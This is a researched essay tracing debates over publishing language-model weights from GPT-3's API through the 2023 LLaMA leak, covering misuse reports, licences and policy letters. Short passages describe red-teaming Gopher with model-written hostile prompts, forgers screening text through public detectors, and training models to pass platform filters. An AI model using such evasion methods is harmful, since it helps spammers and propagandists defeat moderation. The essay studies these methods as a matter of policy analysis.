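In March 2022, Miles Brundage and seven colleagues at OpenAI described what they had learned from almost two years of running the API. They had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. They had not anticipated some of this misuse, and some was more common than they had expected. Their two examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

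OpenAI originally designed its rules and detection systems around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. It admitted acting more slowly on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

OpenAI ran a pilot study in which it allowed longer texts and found that its length limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts that spread misleading content or increase engagement with it might be the greater danger. An advertisement for a fake cure fits in a paragraph, and a fake supporter's comment can be a single sentence. Eric Zelikman and researchers at Middlebury had both drawn attention to short comments in 2019.

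OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds were spammers or whether any were running influence operations. Outsiders could not check its account because it was still "exploring opportunities" to publish statistics. Even so, this was much better evidence about misuse than anyone had for GPT-2. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, it might never have learned about the medical spam.

### Why so little disinformation turned up

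One explanation is that OpenAI was wrong to treat fake news as the main danger. It had looked for political deception from the start, but other kinds of misuse were more prominent than it had expected. This fits the sceptics' view that propagandists already had enough cheap writing. The case for withholding weights would not be entirely mistaken, though, because OpenAI had also listed spam and abusive posts among its worries in 2019.

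Monitoring may also have kept propagandists away. OpenAI's review form asked developers for a company, a website and a LinkedIn page. A government agency could invent all of these, but it would still leave a record of its drafts with an American company. When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list in November 2021, it banned any content meant to influence the political process, even honest campaigning. A propagandist could therefore expect to lose the account if OpenAI recognised the propaganda.

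Musser found that monitoring adds very little to a propagandist's costs once open models are available. No open model was as good as GPT-3 in 2020, so monitoring is most likely to have deterred propagandists in the API's first year or so. Musser also concluded that even a government running many large campaigns would be unlikely to save money by training its own model. CSET had judged that countries such as China and Russia could deploy a model like GPT-3, but that does not mean they would find it worthwhile. If Musser is right, control over existing models could have mattered more to governments than the critics of 2019 assumed.

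A third possibility is that propagandists used GPT-3 and OpenAI didn't recognise them. A racist fantasy or a sales pitch for a miracle cure can be recognised from the text alone, but a post opposing sanctions on China looks the same whether it comes from a student or from a foreign agent with forty accounts. The deception lies in who posts it and how often, which OpenAI can't see because the posting happens on a social network. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that an influence operation need not contain false statements.

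Uneven detection can badly distort a count like OpenAI's. Suppose that 200 spammers and 200 propagandists used GPT-3, and that OpenAI caught 80% of the spammers but only 5% of the propagandists. It would have stopped 160 spammers and 10 propagandists, and would naturally have concluded that spam was the bigger problem. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem, since it asked in the same post what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

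The number of actors is also a poor measure of harm, since one influence operation might have done more damage than fifty spammers. Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred influence operations since 2016, according to Goldstein and colleagues, who add that this probably undercounts the total. Far more people sell fake pills, so influence operations would have made up a small share of the hundreds of actors even if many of them had adopted GPT-3.

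OpenAI's evidence supports the first explanation only weakly. It shows clearly that spam and abuse were real and that OpenAI had underestimated them. To find out whether GPT-3 was used in influence operations, somebody would have had to compare the posts that social networks removed with the text GPT-3 had generated. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that, without working with the developer, a social media company would struggle to tell whether a campaign had used a language model. An API makes this comparison possible because the developer can keep records of what the model generates. But *Beyond Release* (2025) cautions that open and closed release may both leave some misuse unaddressed, and that technical measures can fail on hosted models too.

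### How far safety and revenue can be separated

OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. When the API appeared, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) remarked that OpenAI, which had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse, now wanted to sell one. Shevlane thought OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about harms such as mass-produced disinformation.

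Safety and commercial motives both favored an API, so the decision cannot show which mattered more. Some of OpenAI's later work also served both. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, for safety research, and reported that customers overwhelmingly preferred it. Usage limits meant to stop spammers also helped honest customers control their spending.

Choices where safety and sales conflicted are more informative about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI kept a waiting list for 17 months and turned away political campaigns and makers of adult content, all of whom would have paid. This is fair evidence that it took misuse seriously, though a company may also give up some sales to avoid a scandal. Its later decision to stop reviewing applications in advance is harder to interpret. The change was good for sales, and OpenAI said it was also good for safety, but outsiders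 could not judge the safety claim without published statistics.

Shevlane acknowledged a more basic objection, that an API concentrates power in profit-seeking companies that answer to nobody for their decisions about access. He replied that governments could set the rules, or that an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who might use them. He also doubted that publishing weights would give ordinary people much power, because each person who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say in how others use it. These replies are reasonable, but neither kind of oversight existed for GPT-3, and OpenAI itself decided who got access, who had broken the rules and what to tell the public.

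The two motives are easiest to tell apart once somebody else publishes a comparable model, because withholding the weights then prevents much less misuse, while the commercial reason for doing so remains as strong. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, noted that models only slightly less capable than GPT-3 were already public, with no restrictions on their use. A spammer whom OpenAI had cut off could download one of those. A 2022 email about open models by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shows that he was thinking about competition.

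## 2021 to 2022: some developers publish weights and others keep them private

While OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, other organisations built their own large language models. They made very different decisions about what to do with the weights, although many of them reported the same faults in their models.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights | Who could download the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
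| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Nobody outside the company |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | Nobody outside the company |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Nobody outside the company |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers |
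| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, under a licence that forbids certain uses |

### Google and DeepMind keep their models private

DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, built Gopher in 2020 and described it a year later. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Scaling Language Models*, "We will not make this model available publicly", but gave no reason. They did list the uses that worried them most, which were writing disinformation and racist, sexist or otherwise toxic text.

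They also found that larger versions of Gopher responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text. This trend disappeared when they began each conversation with an instruction to be respectful. But in a parallel study, researchers used Gopher to write hostile questions for the instructed version, which answered some with discriminatory jokes and insults.

Rae and colleagues came closest to giving a reason for withholding the weights when they discussed how to prevent such harms. They thought developers could deal with many of these harms better in each application than during training, because a chatbot should avoid toxic language while a translation program may have to reproduce it. The measures they suggested included monitoring and "controlled or staged release strategies". A developer that publishes weights loses control over the applications, which is a reason to keep the weights private,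 at least until the safeguards are ready.

Google's LaMDA was a family of models for conversation. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that making the model larger did little for its safety, while fine-tuning helped much more. They paid people to label replies as safe or unsafe, then trained LaMDA to score its own candidate replies and discard the unsafe ones before the user saw them. Anyone with the weights could have skipped the scoring step.

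The filter was also incomplete. Most people who tested LaMDA by trying to provoke it found common problems but missed rare ones. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that someone could use such a model to damage a person's reputation or spread misinformation by imitating how that person talks.

Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, gave more direct evidence of Google's motives. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked her why Google did not release its language models and quoted her answer in *Publication decisions for large language models*. She said ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" and that her managers were genuinely worried about the models falling into the wrong hands. She added that Google was very sceptical of using generative models even in its internal products.

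That last detail makes her account more believable. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have kept the weights private but used the models itself. But an offensive chatbot would have embarrassed Google, so caution could also have been good for business. Cottier concluded that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had all based publication decisions partly on fears of misuse, and that protecting commercial secrets was apparently another motive for withholding models.

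Bias and toxicity are weaker reasons to withhold weights than the spam and disinformation that OpenAI feared in 2019. Withholding weights may prevent deliberate harm by spammers, but the harm from bias is mostly accidental, for example when an employer uses a biased model to sort job applications. The developer can avoid much of this harm by not selling the model for such work, and outside researchers may need the weights to find and correct the bias.

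### Meta shares a more toxic model

Meta used the same kind of evidence to argue for sharing. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, set out to replicate GPT-3 and give researchers the weights. They found that OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic text than either GPT-3 or PaLM. On a test of stereotypes in which higher scores mean more bias, it scored 69.5, against 67.2 for GPT-3. But it was much better at recognising hate speech, scoring 0.81 out of 1, against 0.67 for GPT-3, when classifying statements as racist, sexist or neither.

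Zhang and colleagues thought that both results came partly from the large amount of unmoderated social media in OPT's training text. They were less sure about the comparison with GPT-3 because they could test it only through OpenAI's API, which they suspected added safety controls that the original model lacked. Without the weights, outside researchers cannot be certain which system they are measuring.

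Meta wanted a faithful copy of GPT-3, so it did not try to make OPT less toxic. Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and argued that the whole research community should help define its risks, which would require access to the models. They also wanted to spare other laboratories the cost and pollution of training their own. They estimated that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, or about twice that including failed runs and other experiments, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3.

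Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and companies could apply for the full model under a non-commercial licence. Zhang and colleagues said this limit would focus work on the model's weaknesses before companies used it more widely. They did not present it as a way to stop spammers, and it would have done little to stop them, because Meta also released smaller versions with up to 66 billion weights. The largest of these was 44 times the size of the GPT-2 that OpenAI had withheld three years earlier. It took up 132 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so few people could run it at home, but a spammer could have used a smaller version.

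### EleutherAI publishes for everyone

Connor Leahy, who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao in July 2020. It began as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. The group gave three reasons for publishing in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*:

1. Some safety research needs the weights of a large model, especially research into how models work internally. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so models of its size were safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.
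2. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that simply making a known kind of model larger would work. Well-funded groups could then build their own.
3. Withholding models does not fix society's weakness for false information. EleutherAI called it "security theatre", which costs companies little while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms go on spreading disinformation.

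The first reason has the most evidence. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) listed several papers on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. Their own model could run on two high-end gaming graphics cards, so many university departments and determined hobbyists could use it. But an API would have been enough for some of this research. Cottier thought APIs already served a large fraction of researchers who wanted to study how models behave, though studying their internal workings requires the weights.

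The second reason concerns who causes the harm. EleutherAI thought the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably cause more than 99% of it, and that they could get a model anyway. Black and colleagues added that governments and companies rich enough to train a model were far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". That may be true of any one individual, but a public release reaches many thousands. OpenAI's experience with the API suggests that small-scale misuse was common, though it does not show how much harm that misuse did in total.

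EleutherAI was right that rich organisations could build such models. By the time it wrote its post, Microsoft, Google, the Korean company Naver and several Chinese groups had announced their own large models. But it underestimated how long everyone else would have to wait. It cited OpenAI's estimate that OpenAI was at best about six months ahead of anyone copying its work. According to Cottier, it took more than two years for anyone to openly publish models comparable to GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI published in February 2022, was less than an eighth of GPT-3's size.

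Withholding GPT-3's weights therefore delayed public access to a comparable model by several times the four to seven months that Shevlane estimates for GPT-2. Cost explains much of the difference. Cottier estimated that the computing for OPT-175B cost about $6 million, while the Brown students had spent about $50,000 training a copy of GPT-2. The delay also lasted longer because the other large developers kept their weights private, when any of them could have ended it by publishing.

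Cottier estimated that EleutherAI might have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner if OpenAI had published its training code, and that the training settings in the GPT-3 paper probably saved the group about two weeks. These are one researcher's guesses, with wide margins of error, and they leave out the encouragement of knowing that the method worked. But they suggest that the need for money and engineering delayed open copies more than missing information did.

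Even two years overstates the delay for simpler kinds of misuse. A spammer who needs only two plausible sentences can use a weaker model than GPT-3, and GPT-J was available to download a year after the GPT-3 API opened.

EleutherAI's third reason has the same weakness as Hugh Zhang's defence of releasing GPT-2. Both he and the group compared language models to Photoshop, but people can learn to distrust a fake picture more easily than a crowd of fake commenters. Giving troll farms better tools may do harm, even though the farms would keep operating if models were withheld.

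Leahy kept some of his caution from 2019, and EleutherAI accepted that some models would be too dangerous to publish. The group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the example gave little guidance about models ten or a hundred times larger than GPT-3.

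### BLOOM and the limits of a licence

BigScience tried to make its model BLOOM available to everyone while forbidding harmful uses. It released the model, which wrote in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, under what it called a Responsible AI License. The BigScience paper *BLOOM* (2022) describes this as a balance between unrestricted access and responsible use. The licence's 13 restrictions included bans on using BLOOM to deceive or impersonate others, to give medical advice, or to publish text without saying that a machine had written it.

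The owner of a model under a licence of this kind allows people to copy and use it if they accept certain terms, and can take them to court if they break those terms. Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that anyone who passes such a model on must include at least the same restrictions. BLOOM's licence also applied this requirement to modified versions, including fine-tuned versions and new models trained on BLOOM's output. Otherwise, a user could have escaped the restrictions by changing the model slightly.

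To enforce the licence against a spammer, BigScience would have to find the spam, show that BLOOM generated it, identify the sender, and bring the case before a court with power over that person. Even if each step had a one in ten chance of success, given success at the previous ones, only one spammer in 10,000 would face a penalty. A penalty of $100,000 would then add $10 to a spammer's expected costs. Many spammers are already breaking fraud laws, so a licence they never signed is unlikely to deter them. It is also legally uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

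An API provider can close a spammer's account without knowing the spammer's real name. BigScience could not do this to people who downloaded BLOOM's weights. Its licence allowed others to offer BLOOM through their own services, which could monitor for abuse, but users could avoid this monitoring by downloading the weights.

BLOOM's licence is better suited to preventing accidents. Hospitals and police forces are easy to identify, have lawyers and generally want to obey the law. If the model was too unreliable for medical advice, a written prohibition could keep it out of a clinic. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the restrictions drew on the model's known limitations, the opinions of BigScience's participants and the European Union's proposed AI law, among other sources.

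The rules also mainly burden the people who follow them. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that BigScience opened on Hugging Face, one user objected to the rule that machine-written text must carry a notice. The user argued that an honest shopkeeper who drafted an advertisement with BLOOM would have to add the notice, while a propagandist would leave it out.

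### GPT-4chan and Galactica

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, announced GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J he had fine-tuned on several years of posts from a section of the forum 4chan notorious for racism. He used the model to run bots on the same forum without telling its users, and put the weights on Hugging Face. Many researchers condemned the experiment, and Hugging Face blocked further downloads.

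Kilcher's bots exposed people to abusive text and deceived them about who was writing it. The text probably added little harm on that forum, since users were already writing plenty of the same kind. The deception was new, but it ended when he turned off the bots. Publishing the weights created a separate risk because it let other people do the same thing elsewhere, perhaps on a forum for teenagers, where the added harm could have been much greater.

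Blocking the downloads made this only slightly harder. Some people already had copies of the model, and anyone else could repeat Kilcher's work with GPT-J and a collection of old posts. Kilcher could run the experiment cheaply because EleutherAI had published GPT-J a year earlier. The experiment is fair evidence that one person could turn an open model into a source of hateful posts, as Middlebury's researchers had predicted in 2019. It is weaker evidence about malicious users, because Kilcher announced what he had done. A licence like BLOOM's might have restrained him because his identity was public, but it would not have restrained an anonymous extremist.

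In November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts to help researchers summarise papers and write about science, and put a public demo online. Galactica often wrote false statements in the confident style of a journal article. Meta withdrew the demo after three days, following reports that the model could produce political and scientific misinformation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of such systems, recounted this in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*.

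The demo mainly endangered people who trusted it. A student could ask about a drug, get an invented study and believe it, even though no one intended harm. Meta stopped this by closing the website. Like an API, a demo also gives its owner some control over deliberate misuse.

The weights posed less danger to a careless student, who probably would not have known how to run them. They were more useful to someone who wanted to produce fake science in bulk, and Meta could not recall the downloaded copies. Marcus similarly wrote that others with enough money and skill could repeat the work, because Meta had initially made the model open-source and published a paper describing its methods. The image company Stability AI was already publicly considering its own version.

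Closing the demo was therefore a reasonable response to accidental harm but a poor one to disinformation. It also did little to keep such text off the internet, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public two weeks later, could write much the same nonsense. Marcus reported that the programming site Stack Overflow had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong. Keeping ChatGPT's weights private did nothing to prevent that problem.

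### Altman's email of October 2022

OpenAI was also considering an open release. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman wrote to its board that he would like to create and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do so soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August.

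The email became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Altman wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". He also expected it to make it harder for new projects to raise money. If OpenAI gave away a good model, a rival would gain less attention from publishing a similar one, and investors would have less reason to fund it.

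The email is strong evidence that Altman saw publishing weights as a way to compete. Developers and their critics usually described openness as a service to science or a danger to the public, but in Altman's plan it was also a way to keep newcomers out. The email does not show that Meta, EleutherAI or BigScience thought the same way. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, and it did not publish another open-weight language model until 2025.

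The passage also suggests that Altman no longer thought a model at GPT-3's level was too dangerous to publish. He mentioned no risk of spam or disinformation, even though a model that ran on consumer hardware would have been easier for spammers to use than the original GPT-3. But by then Meta had shared OPT-175B with researchers and anyone could download BLOOM, so another model of the same quality would have added less risk than in 2020. Altman could have believed in 2020 that GPT-3's weights were dangerous and still thought that publishing similar ones in 2022 would make little difference.

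The plan could also have been partly a safety measure, because fewer powerful models might become public if OpenAI's release discouraged other groups from publishing. The remark about funding suggests that commercial advantage was the more likely aim, but Altman may have had both.

The email is even weaker evidence of why OpenAI withheld GPT-3 in the first place, because one executive wrote it more than two years after the API opened, about a model that OpenAI had not yet built. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a safety reason for the company's move away from openness. In an interview excerpted on downes.ca, he said that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so freely, because it made no sense to open-source AI that would one day be extremely powerful. His reason is compatible with Altman's plan, since Sutskever was talking about future systems and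 Altman about one that would only match a model from 2020. Neither man defended the older view that a model had to stay private because it could write convincing spam.

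## February to June 2023: the LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for the weights. A week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, after which anyone could download them. LLaMA was better than any model the public had previously been able to download, so people expected that earlier warnings about spam and disinformation would now come true. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta about these dangers.

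### A strong model in a small file

Earlier research had found which model size gives the best results for a given training budget. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, pointed out that a developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. A smaller model trained for longer can therefore cost less overall. They trained four such models on up to 1.4 trillion fragments of text.

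| Model | Weights | File size at two bytes per weight | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 13 GB | 35.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 billion | 26 GB | 46.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 billion | 65 GB | 57.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 63.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 40 GB | 33.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 GB | 43.9 |

LLaMA 13B was about a thirteenth the size of GPT-3 but beat it on most tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The smaller model ran on a single data-centre chip, which people could rent for a few dollars an hour, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. In 2020, OpenAI had argued that few organisations could have run GPT-3 even with the weights, but that argument did not apply to LLaMA's smaller versions.

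Training the largest version took about a million chip-hours, which would cost about $2 million at $2 an hour.

### Who could have the weights

Meta shared LLaMA's weights only with approved researchers, as it had with OPT-175B. It offered them under a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would consider applications from researchers in universities, government, charities and industry case by case. Meta argued that limited access to large models had held back work on their faults, such as bias, toxicity and the potential to generate misinformation. OpenAI had cited much the same danger of misinformation in 2019 as a reason to withhold GPT-2.

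Meta's vetting seems to have been light. The Decoder reported that, according to many Reddit commenters, Meta gave access without much questioning. In Normal Tech's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that they believed thousands of people had access and thought it very likely that at least one would want to leak the model. They added that many people in the technology world consider it unjust for companies to hoard such models, and that many are simply annoyed at not having them to play with.

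Meta could have vetted every applicant carefully and still lost control of LLaMA's weights, because it was trying to give a whole field of researchers access. If 3,000 people each have a one in a thousand chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. OpenAI had shared the full GPT-2 with four institutions in 2019. If 20 people at those institutions had access, and each had the same one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak was about 2%.

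### The leak and Meta's response

On Friday 3 March, a 4chan user posted a link for downloading LLaMA over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones for The Verge and found that they matched. Somebody asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

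Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta would not give up open research.

Meta also tried to have copies removed. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one user's GitHub page went offline after Meta told GitHub that the copy there infringed its copyright. Such requests could not remove the copies on BitTorrent.

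Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". Universities that respected the licence still had to apply and wait for access, while spammers could download the model immediately. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, defended Meta's right to set terms, even though her own group published its models for everyone. She worried that companies would trust academics less and share less with them.

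### How usable the leaked model was

Like GPT-2, LLaMA continued whatever text a user typed instead of replying as a chatbot would. Getting it to run took some skill. At two bytes per weight, the largest version also needed more memory than even Di Ferrante's four graphics cards had in total.

Alfredo Ortega, a security engineer, soon connected the leaked model to the chat service Discord and called the result BasedGPT. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot* reports that the bot readily ranked ethnic groups from worst to best, but answered "40,579,371" when reporters asked who won the Second World War. Anyone could get such a bot to produce abuse, but it was too unreliable for a fraudster to use for writing to a bank's customers.

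Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply someone could improve LLaMA. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had one of OpenAI's models produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on those 52,000 for three hours, which cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from the new model, Alpaca, and the OpenAI model without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times.

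That test was small and its judges were sympathetic, and Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca often stated falsehoods. Still, an academic team had turned the smallest LLaMA into something like a commercial product for under $600. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output to build competing models, which is one reason the Stanford team allowed only academic use. Another team could have used the same method and ignored the terms.

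Taori and colleagues published their data and code. They accepted that the recipe would show people with bad intentions what was possible, but thought it might also prompt researchers to work on defences. They argued that publishing the code added little danger once they had described the recipe, because the recipe was so simple. They were more careful with a public demo, which they feared could make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. They added a content filter and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that helps others recognise a model's text. They acknowledged that people who trained their own copies could avoid both.

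### Was writing the hard part?

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", and added that publishing such models was a terrible idea. OpenAI had made the same prediction more cautiously about GPT-2, but LLaMA was a far better model and nobody could withdraw it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered within days. People had been predicting a wave of malicious use for years, they wrote, and models only slightly less capable than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for much of that time. Yet they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They thought this was because lies were already cheap to produce. People who run influence operations must also reach an audience and persuade it, and a language model does not supply the audience. In July, Narayanan made the point more firmly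 in Vox's *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model* (2023), saying AI "hasn't made those steps any easier".

Narayanan and Kapoor did not deny that people misused language models. Students were cheating on homework, automated submissions had swamped a science fiction magazine, and the website CNET had published financial advice full of errors. But these people wanted to save time or make money, and were not trying to hurt the reader. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this difference in motive mattered for decisions about weights. A developer can try to train a chatbot to refuse to write misinformation, but it cannot prevent students from using the same chatbot to write essays, so keeping the weights private does little to stop cheating.

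Their comparison with GPT-J understated how much more capable LLaMA was. GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's larger and later model, scored barely above chance on MMLU, and LLaMA 65B scored nearly twice as high. The difference hardly matters for writing a short fake comment, but the years without trouble from GPT-J were weaker evidence about LLaMA's use in frauds that depend on answering a victim's questions sensibly.

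Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about spam also needed correction. It relied on a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, better writing would not help them. Jenna Burrell, who had spent years studying scammers in Nigeria, objected that Herley had used thought experiments and that the real scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. She said they mentioned Nigeria because they could not easily move money from other countries. Narayanan and Kapoor added her objections to their post and called them a compelling reason not to rely on Herley about Nigerian scams.

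Without Herley's argument, the claim that distribution is the constraint still holds for the number of messages but not for their quality. Suppose a scammer's accounts can deliver *d* messages before a platform closes them, and a share *r* of recipients send money. The scammer then has *dr* victims. Cheaper writing does not increase *d*. But a language model may increase *r* by mentioning each recipient's employer or keeping up a friendly correspondence for two weeks, and doubling *r* doubles the number of victims. Narayanan and Kapoor partly conceded this in their further reading list, where they wrote that personalised conversation, more than cheaper messages, was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation.

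A model might also help propagandists reach people. *Disinformation with LLMs*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, agrees that they find this harder than writing, but points out that websites filter posts partly by their wording, so someone could train a model to write text that passes the filter. The article predicts that large companies will cope, because they also check accounts and internet addresses, but that smaller sites will suffer.

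Narayanan and Kapoor said they had no opinion on whether developers should publish weights, and that misuse was only one consideration. But they warned against accepting unsupported claims of misuse from companies that profit from keeping models private, and they asked those companies to publish audits of how people abused their products.

### Would anyone notice?

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, as a rough test, that people should reconsider the risk if reports of malicious use were still missing a few months after the leak. A reader objected under the Normal Tech post that the test ignored operations that succeed because nobody detects them, which would probably be most of them. The reader also accused Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that influence operations could not get bigger or better. That was a misreading, since they had claimed only that cheaper writing would not make the operations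 bigger or better, but the point about detection was a good one.

Their colleague Matt Salganik had made the point more politely, with a comparison to biologists who count wild animals. Some species are harder to see than others, so biologists give sightings of them more weight, and malicious users might be similarly hard to see. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this possible but implausible. They said that software for recognising machine-written text makes mistakes about single posts but works much better on large collections, and that a propagandist who went to the trouble of evading it might find it cheaper to write by hand.

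How well this works depends on the size of the operation. Suppose a detector flags 95% of synthetic posts and 5% of human ones. On a site with no synthetic posts, it flags 5% of all posts. If a fifth of the posts are synthetic, it flags 23%, an obvious increase. But if 1% are synthetic, which is still a big campaign on a large site, it flags 5.9%, and the site's staff can't distinguish that from an ordinary error in their estimate of the false alarm rate.

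Evading detection need not be difficult, either. The Grover team had shown in 2019 that a forger can automatically run articles through a public detector and post only those that pass. A few months without reports of misuse would therefore be good evidence that the flood Ladish predicted had not happened, but rather weak evidence that no competent group was misusing LLaMA.

### The letter of 6 June

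Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In May they held a hearing on AI where Sam Altman was among the witnesses (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). On 6 June they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA. Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) published the letter with its footnotes, so readers can see where each example came from.

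The senators opened with the risk of "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms". Later they added obscene material involving children. Spam, impersonation for fraud, and abuse had been on OpenAI's list in February 2019, but the senators left out the first item on that list, misleading news. The word "misinformation" appears in their letter only in a quotation from Meta. They did not mention elections, foreign propaganda, or biology, though their subcommittee heard testimony about biological weapons the following month.

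The senators did not explain why they left out disinformation. Fraud is already a crime, and a Democrat and a Republican could probably agree that it is bad more easily than they could agree on what counts as a false political claim. In May, Genetic Literacy Project's *Battle between Meta’s open-source AI and proprietary ChatGPT and Google systems* (2023) still attributed growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI to worries about disinformation, hate speech and other toxic content. The two senators could leave disinformation out of their case against releasing weights, but their letter alone doesn't show that the old fear had gone.

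The senators wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in its "size and sophistication". It was more sophisticated, but BLOOM, which anyone could already download, was larger, with 176 billion weights. LLaMA was easier to misuse than BLOOM partly because it was smaller.

For evidence of harm, the senators offered six examples:

| Example | System | Who controlled access |
|---|---|---|
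| Sexual deepfakes of real people | Stable Diffusion | Nobody, once the weights were public |
| Malware, phishing and financial fraud | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Obscene text about children | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| A note from a pretended son asking for money | LLaMA | Nobody, after the leak |
| Tinder profiles and conversations | LLaMA | Nobody, after the leak |
| Incorrect and troubling answers | Alpaca's demo | Stanford |

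In three of the six, somebody could watch the users and shut the system down.

### A percentage from 2019

After mentioning Stable Diffusion, the senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes of real people feature women "96% of the time", citing a Fast Company article about a count of deepfake videos. The count comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection. They found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. On the pornographic sites where they checked who appeared in the videos, the share of women was 100%.

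So the senators misstated what the figure measured, although the correct quantity would have supported their argument better. The figure also cannot show how people used Stable Diffusion. Ajder and colleagues published it almost three years before Stability AI released that image generator, and they were counting videos, made mostly by putting one person's face on another's body.

The same study contains an example that better supports the senators' argument. In June 2019, anonymous programmers began selling DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. After a critical article brought a rush of visitors, the makers took down their website and said the world was not ready for the app. Other people repackaged it and shared it through code-sharing sites and torrents, and two new websites sold what they called improved versions. Ajder and colleagues concluded that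 the makers had lost control of the app as soon as people could download it. The senators made the same argument about LLaMA, and DeepNude had real victims. However, DeepNude is evidence about images, and Kapoor and colleagues later found the added risk from open models much clearer for sexual images than for text.

### What Europol had tested

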